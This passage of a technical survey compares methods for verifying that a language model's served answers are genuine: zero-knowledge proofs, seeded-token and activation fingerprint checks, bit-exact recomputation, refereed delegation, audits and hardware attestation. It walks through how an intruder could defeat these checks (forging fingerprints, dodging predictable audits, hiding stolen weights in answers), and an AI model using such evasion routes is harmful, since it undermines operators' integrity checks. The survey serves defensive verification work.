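NanoZK's feed-forward proof takes 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, although the number of weights grows 144-fold over that range. Wang attributes this to a fixed-size circuit that smaller models leave partly empty. But the circuit has 2¹⁷ rows, or about 131,000, and a feed-forward block in GPT-2 has about 4.7 million weights, so each row would have to account for about 36 of them. Someone other than Wang should confirm that the circuit covers every multiplication before anyone relies on it.

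ZK-DeepSeek, by Yunxiao Wang, aims at a far larger model, an integer version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The prover cuts each matrix into small segments, proves them separately, and then merges the proofs in pairs until a single proof covers the entire inference. Each merged proof shows that the two earlier ones were valid. According to the preprint, the final proof's size and verification time stay constant however large the model is.

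That helps the verifier, but the prover still has to make all the small proofs. To multiply an *a* × *n* matrix of activations by an *n* × *b* matrix of weights, ZK-DeepSeek needs on the order of *an* + *nb* constraints instead of *anb*. This is a large saving with 1,000 tokens but no saving with one (*a* = 1), because *nb* constraints remain, one for every weight.

Yunxiao Wang therefore proposes to prove the part that concerns the weights once and reuse it. But that part depends on the random number used in the check, so reusing it means reusing the number too. As with Freivalds' test, this is unsafe if the prover knows the number in advance, and the system would have to prevent cheating in some other way.

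Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed *OpenLLM* to make proofs easier to build for new models. They design a proof for each basic operation and combine these into a proof of a complete inference, so a model with a different architecture can reuse the same parts. Their preprint claims smaller proofs than earlier systems and verification that takes less computation. For proving speed, it claims only that OpenLLM is competitive with systems in which the prover and verifier exchange messages.

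### Attestable's alpha results

On 11 August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been considered impossible until the company solved the problem. Its founders include former executives of the blockchain company StarkWare. According to Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv*, investors put in nearly $20 million before the company had a product.

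*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the IT firm noze, compares Attestable's announcement with the company's more cautious technical post. Attestable tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on a single H100. It reports a rate of 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for a batch of four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are between 4.35 and 7.92 mebibytes long, and an ordinary processor checks them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. Attestable calls these alpha results and says it still has substantial optimisation to do.

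If the figures are right, Attestable proves text from a 31-billion-parameter model 37 times as fast as DeepProve proves text from Gemma 3 without distributed proving. But noze lists several things that outsiders could not check as of 12 August. The technical post does not name the proof system or include a soundness analysis, so nobody can assess the claims of 100-bit security and resistance to quantum computers. It also omits the total proving time and the prover's memory requirements, and third parties had no public software to repeat the test.

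The post is also inconsistent about limitations. In one place Attestable lists two temporary ones, a maximum of 16,000 tokens (the model itself can handle 256,000) and the use of integers for matrix products, but elsewhere it calls 8-bit integers the only current limitation.

Attestable's results are plausible, since Solberg's Sable also proves answers from a model of about this size, though without hiding the weights. But Attestable's figures come from a company describing its own early-stage product, so they are weaker evidence than DeepProve's.

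The figures in the table below come from each system's own developers, except those for zkGPT, which rival groups measured. The 8.5 seconds is zkAgent's figure for zkGPT's total verification time divided by 512 tokens.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time and hardware | Verification time and proof size | Arithmetic | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | One pass over 64 tokens | 147.7 s on 192 processor cores | About 8.5 s | Integers | USENIX Security 2025 |
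| NanoZK | Test model of width 128 | One layer | 94.2 s on one processor | 1.7 s for the attention part; 5.7 KB | 16-bit fixed point | ICICS 2026 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Complete answers | 0.34 s per token | 1 to 3.7 s | Integers | CCS 2026 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | Complete answers | 0.70 s per token | 1 to 3.7 s | Integers | CCS 2026 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | A transcript of 512 tokens | 205 s in total, 0.40 s per token | 0.42 s | Integers | Preprint |
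| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | A text of 16,000 tokens | 0.019 s per token on one H100, from the stated rate | 0.16 to 0.65 s; 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | Integers for matrix products, floating point for most of the rest | None; company's alpha results |

### The cost of a 2,000-token answer

A long chatbot answer might have 2,000 tokens. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 at once, so for this model the example uses four answers of 500 tokens each. Based on the *zkComposer* measurements, GPT-2 needs about 1.5 milliseconds per token on a large machine, or 3 seconds for 2,000 tokens. This is probably an underestimate, because generating tokens one at a time is slower than processing a finished text.

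At 174 tokens a minute, DeepProve would take about 11.5 minutes to prove the 2,000 tokens in the four answers, about 230 times as long as the model took to produce them. For Gemma 3, the proof would take 23 minutes. If the distributed rate of 1,855 tokens a minute applies to GPT-2, the proof would take 65 seconds, but the operator would have to pay for the extra machines. A 50-token reply to the nurse would take about 17 seconds to prove on the basic system, though GPT-2 is far too weak to give medical advice.

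The comparison by Wang and colleagues implies that zkGPT, with one proof per token, would take about 307 seconds (767 × 0.40) to prove each token. Proving 2,000 tokens would take about seven days, and the verifier would then need 4.7 hours to check an output that takes 3 seconds to compute.

Even DeepProve saves the verifier no computing in this example. Checking four proofs takes between 4 and 15 seconds, and a machine with the weights could run GPT-2 again in less time. A proof becomes worthwhile if the verifier does not have the weights, or if the model is so large that running it again takes much more computing than a few seconds of verification.

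### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Several groups have given up the full guarantee in exchange for speed. Whether their schemes are good enough depends on the attacker. Most of the schemes target a dishonest provider, which has to cheat on a large scale to save much money, whereas an intruder may want to change only one answer.

In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the server commits to every activation. The verifier then picks one of the model's outputs at random and traces a path back to the input. At each step it recomputes one activation from the values that feed into it, using the genuine weights, and then moves to a random one of those values. Checking only a path cuts the server's proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Checking single activations scattered over the model would work less well, because a false computation often looks normal in the early layers. In tests with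 an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the verifier caught every substitute model that behaved very differently from the genuine one, and attempts to forge a consistent set of activations failed.

The scheme does not guarantee that the output is exactly correct, and it reveals parts of the model. Its formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a model with substantially different behaviour. Suppose an intruder changes the weights of one neuron in a layer of 4,096 and runs everything else honestly. If the verifier chooses its path uniformly at random, the path passes through that neuron about once in 4,096 checks, so the verifier would need about 2,800 checks for a 50% chance of detecting the change.

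Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol that uses two servers and assumes at least one is honest. If the servers' answers differ, a referee finds the first step at which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, then checks only that step. If an intruder controls both servers, the user receives a wrong answer without warning.

**Checking selected layers.** *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) also has the server commit to its activations, but the verifier checks only the layers that matter most for the output. For LLaMA2, this adds 0.97% to the server's running time, and the verifier's work amounts to another 0.12%. Errors in unchecked layers can go unnoticed. The scheme also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters from a secret and then destroys the secret. Anyone who kept a copy could forge openings of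 the commitments.

NanoZK offers a similar shortcut for auditors who can't check every layer. Zhaohui Wang ranks the layers by sensitivity, meaning how strongly small changes in them affect the output. The top half of GPT-2's layers accounts for 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. Wang presents the method as a way to save effort, not as a security guarantee, because an attacker who learns which layers the auditor will skip can tamper with those.

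**Proving a few requests.** *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cryptographic proof but uses it for only a small fraction of requests. If the auditor picks 1% of requests at random, and the server cannot tell in advance which ones, a provider that cheats 1,000 times has a 99.996% chance of being caught, while an intruder who changes one answer has a 1% chance. The method therefore suits its stated purpose, detecting model substitution and overbilling, much better than it suits the hospital.

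**Hiding test tokens in the prompt.** *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on private inference, a group of methods that let a server run a model on a prompt it cannot read. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions and arranges the attention so that they and the real prompt do not affect each other. A trusted party has already calculated the logits that the genuine model gives for these tokens. The server cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it is supposed to have to run the right model on all of them.

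The test is sensitive to changes in the model. Rounding differences between runs of the same model changed the logits by a total of at most 10.9, while one step of additional training changed them by at least 471. Pal and colleagues found that their protocol was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for a single pass of Llama-2-7B.

The user checks only the test tokens. If the server miscalculates one token in a 100-token prompt, there is a 97% chance that the user doesn't check that token. The weights have to be public, and the test does not show that the server sampled the next token fairly. The method also requires private inference, which is slower than ordinary inference.

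*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) divides the computation between two servers and the user's device without revealing the question to either server. The device checks the result using information that the model's owner published with the weights. The servers do no more work than they would for ordinary inference. For Llama 2-70B, the device must store 179 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the whole model.

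In exchange, the user needs a device that can take part in the computation, a model with public weights and two servers that do not work together. An intruder who controlled both servers would break that last assumption, so they should belong to different operators with separate administrators. The preprint's method protects against a compromised data centre without the heavy computation that proving requires, but a company that keeps its weights secret cannot use it.

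### The prospect of real-time proofs

Proving has become much faster. ZKML took about an hour to prove one GPT-2 pass in 2024, and DeepProve now takes about a third of a second per token, roughly 10,000 times less. Polyhedra, a blockchain company that develops proof technology, says it is moving steadily towards proofs that keep up with inference. Attestable's stated rate would already keep up with a person reading.

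Some researchers are much less hopeful. Anchuri and colleagues write that full proofs for machine-learning models "still appear to be infeasible", and Pal and colleagues say the same of large models. But both groups base this view on zkLLM, which is two years old. Still, some of the recent gains were one-off, because they came from covering a whole answer with one proof.

Estimates of the overhead vary widely. Anchuri and colleagues put it at at least 1,000 times the original computation. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, also mentions a 1,000-fold increase, but noze notes that the paper's two timings for a small model differ by a factor of only 75. The factor for NanoZK's feed-forward block is 26, but this is measured against NumPy, a general-purpose mathematics library that is slow compared with the software operators use.

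At the overhead factor of 230 from the example above, a company that runs its model on 1,000 GPUs would need hardware equivalent to another 230,000 to prove all its answers as fast as it produces them. Dividing a proof among many machines shortens the wait for each answer but leaves the total hardware needed roughly unchanged.

Long texts make the problem harder. In a layer where every token attends to all the earlier ones, a text 16 times as long requires about 256 times as many attention scores. Extending Attestable's limit from 16,000 tokens to the 256,000 that Gemma 4 can handle would therefore multiply the work in such layers by far more than 16.

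Proofs within minutes look realistic for open models with about 30 billion parameters, provided that outsiders can confirm results like Attestable's. Measurements so far do not support expecting proofs at conversational speed for the largest commercial models, but an operator may not need that speed for every answer. Zhaohui Wang designed NanoZK for audits after the event and for medical and legal decisions in which people can wait a few minutes, and leaves live conversation to other methods such as trusted hardware.

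## Experiments in rerunning a model to check its output

An operator that keeps a clean copy of its model on a trusted machine can check an answer without a proof, by running the same question through the clean copy. This method, called recomputation, covers the weights, code and cached intermediate results together, because a change to any of them does harm only if it changes the output.

Checking a model's output by rerunning it is difficult because two honest machines often give different answers to the same question, even with the same sampling seed. Some researchers measure how much honest runs differ and flag only larger differences. Others try to make the runs match exactly.

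### Why honest runs differ

The differences come from rounding, which depends on the order of addition. The 16-bit numbers in the Toronto group's classifiers have ten fraction bits, which means that between 2,048 and 4,096 they can represent only even numbers. A computer using them rounds 2,049 to 2,048. Adding 2,048, 1 and 1 therefore gives two different totals:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

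2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

GPUs usually keep running totals in 32-bit numbers, which makes rounding errors much smaller. But one pass through a language model involves billions of additions, and each layer builds on the results of the one before.

The order of addition often depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses an order that keeps the whole GPU occupied. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, two processors share the sum and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch contains four requests, the processors have enough work without sharing, so a single processor adds each request's numbers from left to right. For the numbers 2,048, 0, 1 and 1, the shared sum gives 2,050 and the left-to-right sum gives 2,048.

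The results of a rerun depend on the hardware and software too. Each generation of Nvidia GPUs adds numbers in groups whose size is fixed in the chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) also found that a model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between two major versions of Nvidia's software on the same type of GPU.

Such differences change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, and then again in batches of varying size. Most pairs of answers agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost nothing in common. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite a test in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though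 it always picked its most likely token.

### Comparing tokens under the same seed

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small differences. It works with a common way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. The program uses the seed to generate a random number *g* for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the token with the highest value of *z* + *T* × *g*, where *z* is the logit and *T* the temperature. This gives each token the same probability as the softmax formula. The check then has five steps:

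1. The operator logs the prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer to the clean model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. Because each position follows the text the user actually received, an early difference does not spoil the later comparisons.
3. The verifier regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the clean model would have picked at each position.
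4. If this is the token in the answer, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the two tokens' values of *z* + *T* × *g*.
5. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

In the hospital example, the clean model's logits are 2 for "hospital" and 1 for "home". Suppose the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 0.9. With these added to the logits, the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the clean model picks "hospital". The attacker has raised the logit for "home" to 4, so its total on the server is 4.9 and the server picks "home". The verifier records a gap of 2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4.

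For these logits, the altered and clean models produce different words for 61% of seeds. For the rest they produce the same word, so there is no wrong answer to detect. Rounding can also cause a difference, but usually only when the gap is very small.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million tokens for each setup. They compared unmodified runs on different GPUs with runs that had one setting changed. Some changes reduced the resources needed to run the model, by storing the weights in 4 bits or the key-value cache in 8 bits. Others affected sampling, such as a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. They also simulated a bug that replaced 1% of the tokens with random picks from the model's top candidates.

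The results below are given as area under the curve (AUC), a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test, counting only thresholds at which no more than 1% of honest batches cause a false alarm. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took several thousand tokens to detect, because the changed model often produced the same token as the clean model more than 95% of the time.

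The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. The extra rounding noise hid the small temperature change and the mildest version of the bug. Using the same hardware and software for the server and the verifier made the temperature change detectable again, and giving more weight to rare large gaps helped detect the bug. An operator that checks its own servers can easily do both. The mixed-hardware results also leave out one honest program, from Hugging Face, because its differences were as large as those from the 8-bit cache. The false-alarm rate is therefore meaningful only after someone decides which differences count as honest.

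The shared seed makes Token-DiFR harder to fool. A simpler test, cross-entropy, needs no seed and measures how unlikely the tokens are, on average, under the clean model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting the altered model's temperature until the average looked normal, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so the seed has no effect. According to the version of *DiFR* on the ICML 2026 conference website, anyone can therefore check a provider that runs a model with public weights, even without the provider's cooperation. But a dishonest provider could cheat only on requests at other temperatures, and an intruder could also limit tampering to those requests.

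### Fingerprints of internal values

A token contains little information about the calculation that produced it, so the server can also send the verifier a fingerprint, a compact summary of the model's activations, to compare. TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as storing one 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token.

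Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the list of activations by a random matrix, which reduces 4,096 or more numbers to perhaps eight. The verifier does the same with the clean model's activations, using the same matrix, and measures the distance between the two short lists. A random projection roughly preserves distances, so a large difference in the activations will almost always show up in the short lists. Activation-DiFR needed 0.375 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly, compared with 0.75 for TOPLOC. When an A100 ran Qwen3-30B-A3B and an H200 checked it, the two methods needed 30 and 54 bytes per token respectively.

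The table shows how many tokens each of Karvonen and colleagues' methods needed.

| Alteration | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100 to 500 tokens | 1 to 4 tokens |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | About 4 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B; 16 to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Wrong sampling seed | 100 to 500 tokens | Does not check sampling |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand tokens; unreliable for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed GPUs | Does not check sampling |
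| 1% of tokens picked at random from the top two | Detected on Llama 3.1 8B; unreliable for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed GPUs | Does not check sampling |

Fingerprints show that the right model produces the fingerprinted activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote it. A server could write anything, run the correct model over it and send matching fingerprints. A provider trying to save money gains nothing from this, because it still has to run the expensive model. But an intruder isn't trying to save the operator money, and could replace "hospital" with "home", run the clean weights over the altered answer and pass the test. Fingerprints therefore need to accompany a token check with a shared seed, which Karvonen and colleagues also recommend for critical applications.

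All the changes in the table affect answers on every subject, and most are changes that a careless or dishonest provider would make. An attacker who changed only the advice on chest pain would leave nearly every other token unchanged. A gap of 0.4 at one token raises the average over 5,000 tokens by 0.00008, which no threshold could separate from rounding noise. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that with batches of this size, the method verifies the batch as a whole and not each answer in it.

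### The same check against hidden data

An intruder on a server could steal the weights without opening a suspicious connection by hiding them in ordinary answers, using a secret code to choose the words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the shared-seed check to limit how much data can get out this way. In its scenario, which is close to the hospital's, the operator is honest, an attacker fully controls the inference server, and a separate machine rechecks a random sample of the logged answers.

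The number of tokens that the verifier would accept at each position limits how much an attacker can send there. If the verifier would accept only one token, the attacker has no choice and can send nothing, while two acceptable tokens allow at most one bit. Adding up these amounts across all positions gives a limit that holds for any code the attacker might use, provided the attacker avoids setting off the alarm.

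In experiments on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats, rounding left more than one possible token at only about 2% of positions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. At that rate, if a model's weights take up a terabyte and the service sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of one.

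The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. For a service that checks many thousands of answers a day, a rate near 1% would produce constant false alarms, while a rate of 0.01% would be low enough for the alarm to be usable.

The bound also limits tampering, because an intruder who wants to avoid detection can change a word only where the verifier would accept an alternative. A 50-token answer would contain about one such place on average, and the word there would rarely be the one that decides where the patient goes. This limit holds only if the verifier judges every token strictly, since averaging over thousands of tokens gives the intruder far more room.

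Neither paper tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the large model accepts or rejects them. Services increasingly use it to save time, and each version of the technique would need its own checking procedure.

### Making runs identical

The verifier would not need thresholds if honest runs always matched exactly. The most direct way to make them match is to use batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang, the two most widely used open inference programs, both offer them.

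Reports vary widely on how much reproducible output reduces throughput. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24% to 36% with SGLang on Llama-3.1-8B. In another of their tests, one user asked for reproducible output while sharing a server with ten others. The whole batch had to switch to the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues, who tested models with hundreds of billions of parameters, found losses of up to 74%. By contrast, Cankaya cites a loss of about 20% from Thinking Machines Lab, which developed an early set of these kernels, and a claim by DeepSeek that its kernels have minimal overhead. Much of the slowdown may therefore come from unoptimised kernels, although DeepSeek was describing its own software.

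CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The reproducibility test was short, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer, but both the chosen tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. Matching probabilities is a much stricter test than matching words. CoRun suits a busy service, since with a single active request it was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places.

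Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens quickly in batches of any size and corrects them afterwards. After a few dozen tokens, the server runs them through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second run and continues from there. It also replaces the cached intermediate results with those from the second run, because small errors in the cache could change later tokens.

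When every request needed reproducible output, the server had to regenerate at most 11% of its tokens. LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Requests that don't need reproducible output skip the second run. In the test with eleven users, throughput was 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without reproducibility. But Gond and colleagues tested only one small model.

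LLM-42 calls its second run verification, but that run would not reveal an intruder. Both runs use the same server and weights, so altered weights would give the same wrong answer twice. Like CoRun, LLM-42 helps with tamper-evidence only because it lets a clean machine elsewhere, with the same type of GPU and the same software, reproduce the answer exactly.

### Bit-exact recomputation

Cankaya's approach leaves the server's software unchanged. He argues that most inference is already deterministic and only looks random because the verifier doesn't know the conditions. For an exact match, the verifier needs to know the type of GPU, the weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among GPUs, and the batch size at each pass. Most of these rarely change. Logging the batch size adds one whole number per pass, or somewhat more if the server mixes new prompts with answers in progress.

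He tested models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented GPUs. When he fixed these conditions, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit. The exceptions were some models with integer weights. Their kernels let several parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish, which changes from run to run. For Qwen3 8B, switching to a different kernel solved the problem.

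The verifier doesn't need a GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of four Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In one test with Qwen3-4B and a 4,000-token text, he compared 71 million intermediate values from the program with those from a real GPU and found no differences. An attack on Nvidia hardware would not automatically affect such a verifier, because it would not share the GPU's vulnerabilities.

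The imitation covers only one small model, and not the mixture-of-experts designs that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. For texts shorter than 250 tokens, Nvidia's library on the H100 sometimes uses secret kernels that the program cannot yet imitate. The nurse's question and a 50-token reply could easily fall below that length. A verifier with its own H100 would avoid this problem.

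Recording the batch size adds almost no work for the server, but imitating a GPU is slow. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, would take about three large server processors for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. He says this figure should be at least ten times higher to allow for the imitation, which makes about 30 processors. His most pessimistic case starts at 275, so the same correction gives at least 2,750, well above the "tens to hundreds" in his main text. These figures are calculations, not measurements. Cankaya presented the study at an ICML 2026 workshop, where it won a Best Paper award, but nobody seems to have independently repeated it.

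He designed the method for international agreements, where the owner of a data centre may lie about what its computers are doing. An honest operator knows its own weights and software versions, so it needs only the batch sizes from the compromised server. An intruder who reports a false batch size will usually just cause a mismatch. At worst, they could try several sizes until the rounding decides a near-tie in their favour.

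Exact matching also makes fingerprints simpler. The server can send an ordinary hash of its final activations, and the verifier can compare it with the hash from its own rerun. This would not work with approximate matching, because a one-bit difference in the activations changes the entire hash.

### Refereed delegation

With refereed delegation, a hospital whose own computer is far too small to run a large model could still find out which of two providers gave the right answer. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed the approach for ordinary programs, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to machine learning. Anchuri and colleagues' two-server protocol also uses it.

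If the providers' answers differ, the hospital acts as referee and looks for the first step where the two calculations diverged. The providers send hashes of their intermediate results, and the hospital finds the first pair that differs. If it halved the range of possible steps each round, it would find one step in a million after 20 rounds. If the providers send 100 hashes per round, three rounds are enough.

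The referee now has a single operation, such as one matrix product, for which the providers agree on the input but not the output. It computes this operation itself and rejects the provider that got it wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. An honest operator can also use the result to find the damage, because it identifies the operation where the altered server went wrong.

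The method only works if honest providers' outputs match to the last bit. Otherwise, the referee would reject an honest provider over a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, inference with Llama 8B took 98% longer on an A100. Running the model twice at this speed takes about four times the original computing, far less than the 230-fold overhead in the earlier DeepProve example. But RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and models that fit on one GPU, which rules out most large commercial services. Two providers with identical GPUs, software and batch sizes might not need RepOps, if Cankaya's results hold more widely.

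As with the two-server protocol, at least one provider has to be honest. If both providers load their weights from the same file, an intruder could corrupt both with one break-in by altering that file.

### The arithmetic of random audits

Rechecking every answer may be too expensive, so most proposals check a random sample, as *IMMACULATE* does with proofs. Suppose the operator rechecks 1% of answers, the check always recognises an altered one, and an intruder alters *n* answers. The chance of catching at least one is:

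*P* = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of catching at least one altered answer is 95% if 300 were altered, 63% if 100 were, just under 10% if ten were, and 1% if only one was. If the check detects an altered answer only half the time, the chance for 300 falls to 78%.

Cankaya instead bases the calculation on the number of checks. If 0.1% of answers are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many answers the service produces. But if an intruder alters one answer out of ten million, the same number of checks has only a 0.03% chance of finding it.

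If a single answer matters enough, the operator therefore has to recheck that answer before anyone acts on it. For medical advice, the operator could send every reply to the trusted machine and hold it back until the check is complete. The user would then no longer see the answer appear word by word.

A check needs only modest computing because the verifier reads the finished answer in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues say GPUs often process text three to five times as fast this way as when generating it, so a check would take between a fifth and a third of the original computation. Wang and colleagues, the VeriLLM group, put it at about 1%. Even if each check took a third, an operator whose medical answers make up 2% of its traffic could recheck all of them with less than 1% more computing.

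False alarms are a bigger problem when the check has to tolerate rounding. Rinberg and colleagues found that their method rated about 0.1% of correct tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B as maximally suspicious. If these errors are independent and one such token raises an alarm, about 5% of correct 50-token answers would trigger a false alarm, as would 39% of correct 500-token answers. The operator could respond by sending the user the clean machine's answer, which would be safe whether or not the alarm was real. With bit-exact recomputation, rounding would cause no false alarms, and a single wrong token would reveal a change.

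### Trust in the log and the reference copy

All these methods compare the log with a reference, so an intruder who controls either one can defeat them. If the compromised server writes its own log, it can send "home" to the nurse and record "hospital". The trusted machine then reruns the question, gets "hospital" and reports a match. The log therefore has to contain the answer the user received. A gateway the intruder doesn't control could record it, or a separate device could copy it from the network cable. The hospital's software could also keep a hash of each answer to compare with the log.

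The intruder must also be unable to delete log entries, so Rinberg and colleagues assume an append-only log. They let no answer leave the data centre without a matching request, and they keep secret which answers will be rechecked. An intruder who could predict the selection would alter only answers that would not be rechecked, and even rechecking 99% of answers would not catch the changes.

The reference copy needs similar protection. If the trusted machine loads its weights from the same storage as the server, an altered file gives the same wrong answer on both. The trusted machine's weights should therefore match a commitment the operator signed when testing the model, and the machine should have different administrators from the server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case it could have no network connection. Isolation also helps protect the weights from theft, since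 the verifier is one more place to steal them from.

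## Hardware attestation in benchmarks and security tests

Attestation relies on the server's own hardware, so unlike recomputation it does not need a second machine that can run the whole model. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, and a chip signs a report on the software inside it. Checking the report takes very little computing, and according to the manufacturer, the enclave slows the model by only a few per cent. Attestation depends entirely on the security of the hardware and its firmware, which researchers have broken in several ways since 2025.

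### From a key in the chip to a decrypted model

Nvidia says in a blog post that each of its Blackwell GPUs has a private signing key, which is fused in during manufacturing and never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. A valid signature on an attestation report is therefore evidence that the report came from a genuine chip. Intel and AMD processors can also sign such reports.

The report describes the software through a procedure called measured boot. Each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one before handing over to it. A security chip, the trusted platform module, combines these hashes into a single value. If *m*ᵢ is the hash of the *i*th program, the value after that program is:

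*P*ᵢ = H(*P*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ)

AEX uses the same kind of chain for the pieces of an answer. Software can add to the chain but cannot set its value directly, so an attacker who loads a modified program early cannot later restore the expected value.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how an operator can use the report to control access to a model. (Pattern Labs, a security company, now calls itself Irregular.) The operator stores the weights only in encrypted form, and a separate key server holds the decryption key. When an inference server starts, the following happens:

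1. The program in the enclave generates a temporary pair of keys and asks the hardware for a signed report that contains the measurements and the public key.
2. It sends the report to the key server.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.
4. If they match, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the program in the enclave can unlock it.

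A server with modified software fails at the third step and cannot load the model. The operator sees a server that won't start instead of one that gives wrong answers.

According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the enclave on the main processor encrypts the weights again before they go to the GPU, which decrypts them once its own security hardware has verified the environment. The operator therefore relies on two enclaves, and Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU's report together with one from an Intel or AMD processor.

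### What the report covers

The attestation report describes the software and configuration at the time of measurement. Nvidia calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event" and notes that it adds no delay to individual requests. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about individual answers. If the attacker in the hospital example got into the enclave's memory an hour after start-up, the report would not change. After start-up, the operator relies on the enclave to keep the attacker out and gets no warning if it fails.

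Signatures can at least tie an answer to the attested program. The program generates a key pair inside the enclave, includes the public key in the attestation report and signs every answer with the private key. The hospital then knows which program sent the answer, but not whether the program calculated it correctly.

An attestation report may not identify the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the hardware measures a general-purpose loader that can run many models. The loader contains no secrets, so that everyone involved can inspect it. But its measurement is the same whether it loads clean or altered weights, so the loader has to check the weights itself.

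According to Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, its protected containers also do not guard against flaws in the application or an operator who refuses to run it, and the application has to secure its own network connections and storage. An intruder could therefore exploit a bug in a correctly attested inference program, or alter a document before the program reads it.

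### Hashing the weights at load time

The simplest check is for the loader to hash the weights and compare the result with the operator's signed commitment. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say this can take several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor, and tens of minutes for a model of nearly a terabyte. A service that starts extra servers when demand rises cannot easily wait that long.

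SHA-256 is slow for such large files because it processes data in 64-byte blocks and each step needs the result of the previous one, so a processor cannot split a single hash across its cores. Memory is not the bottleneck, since a processor can read about 100 gigabytes per second from it by Spoczynski and Melara's figures.

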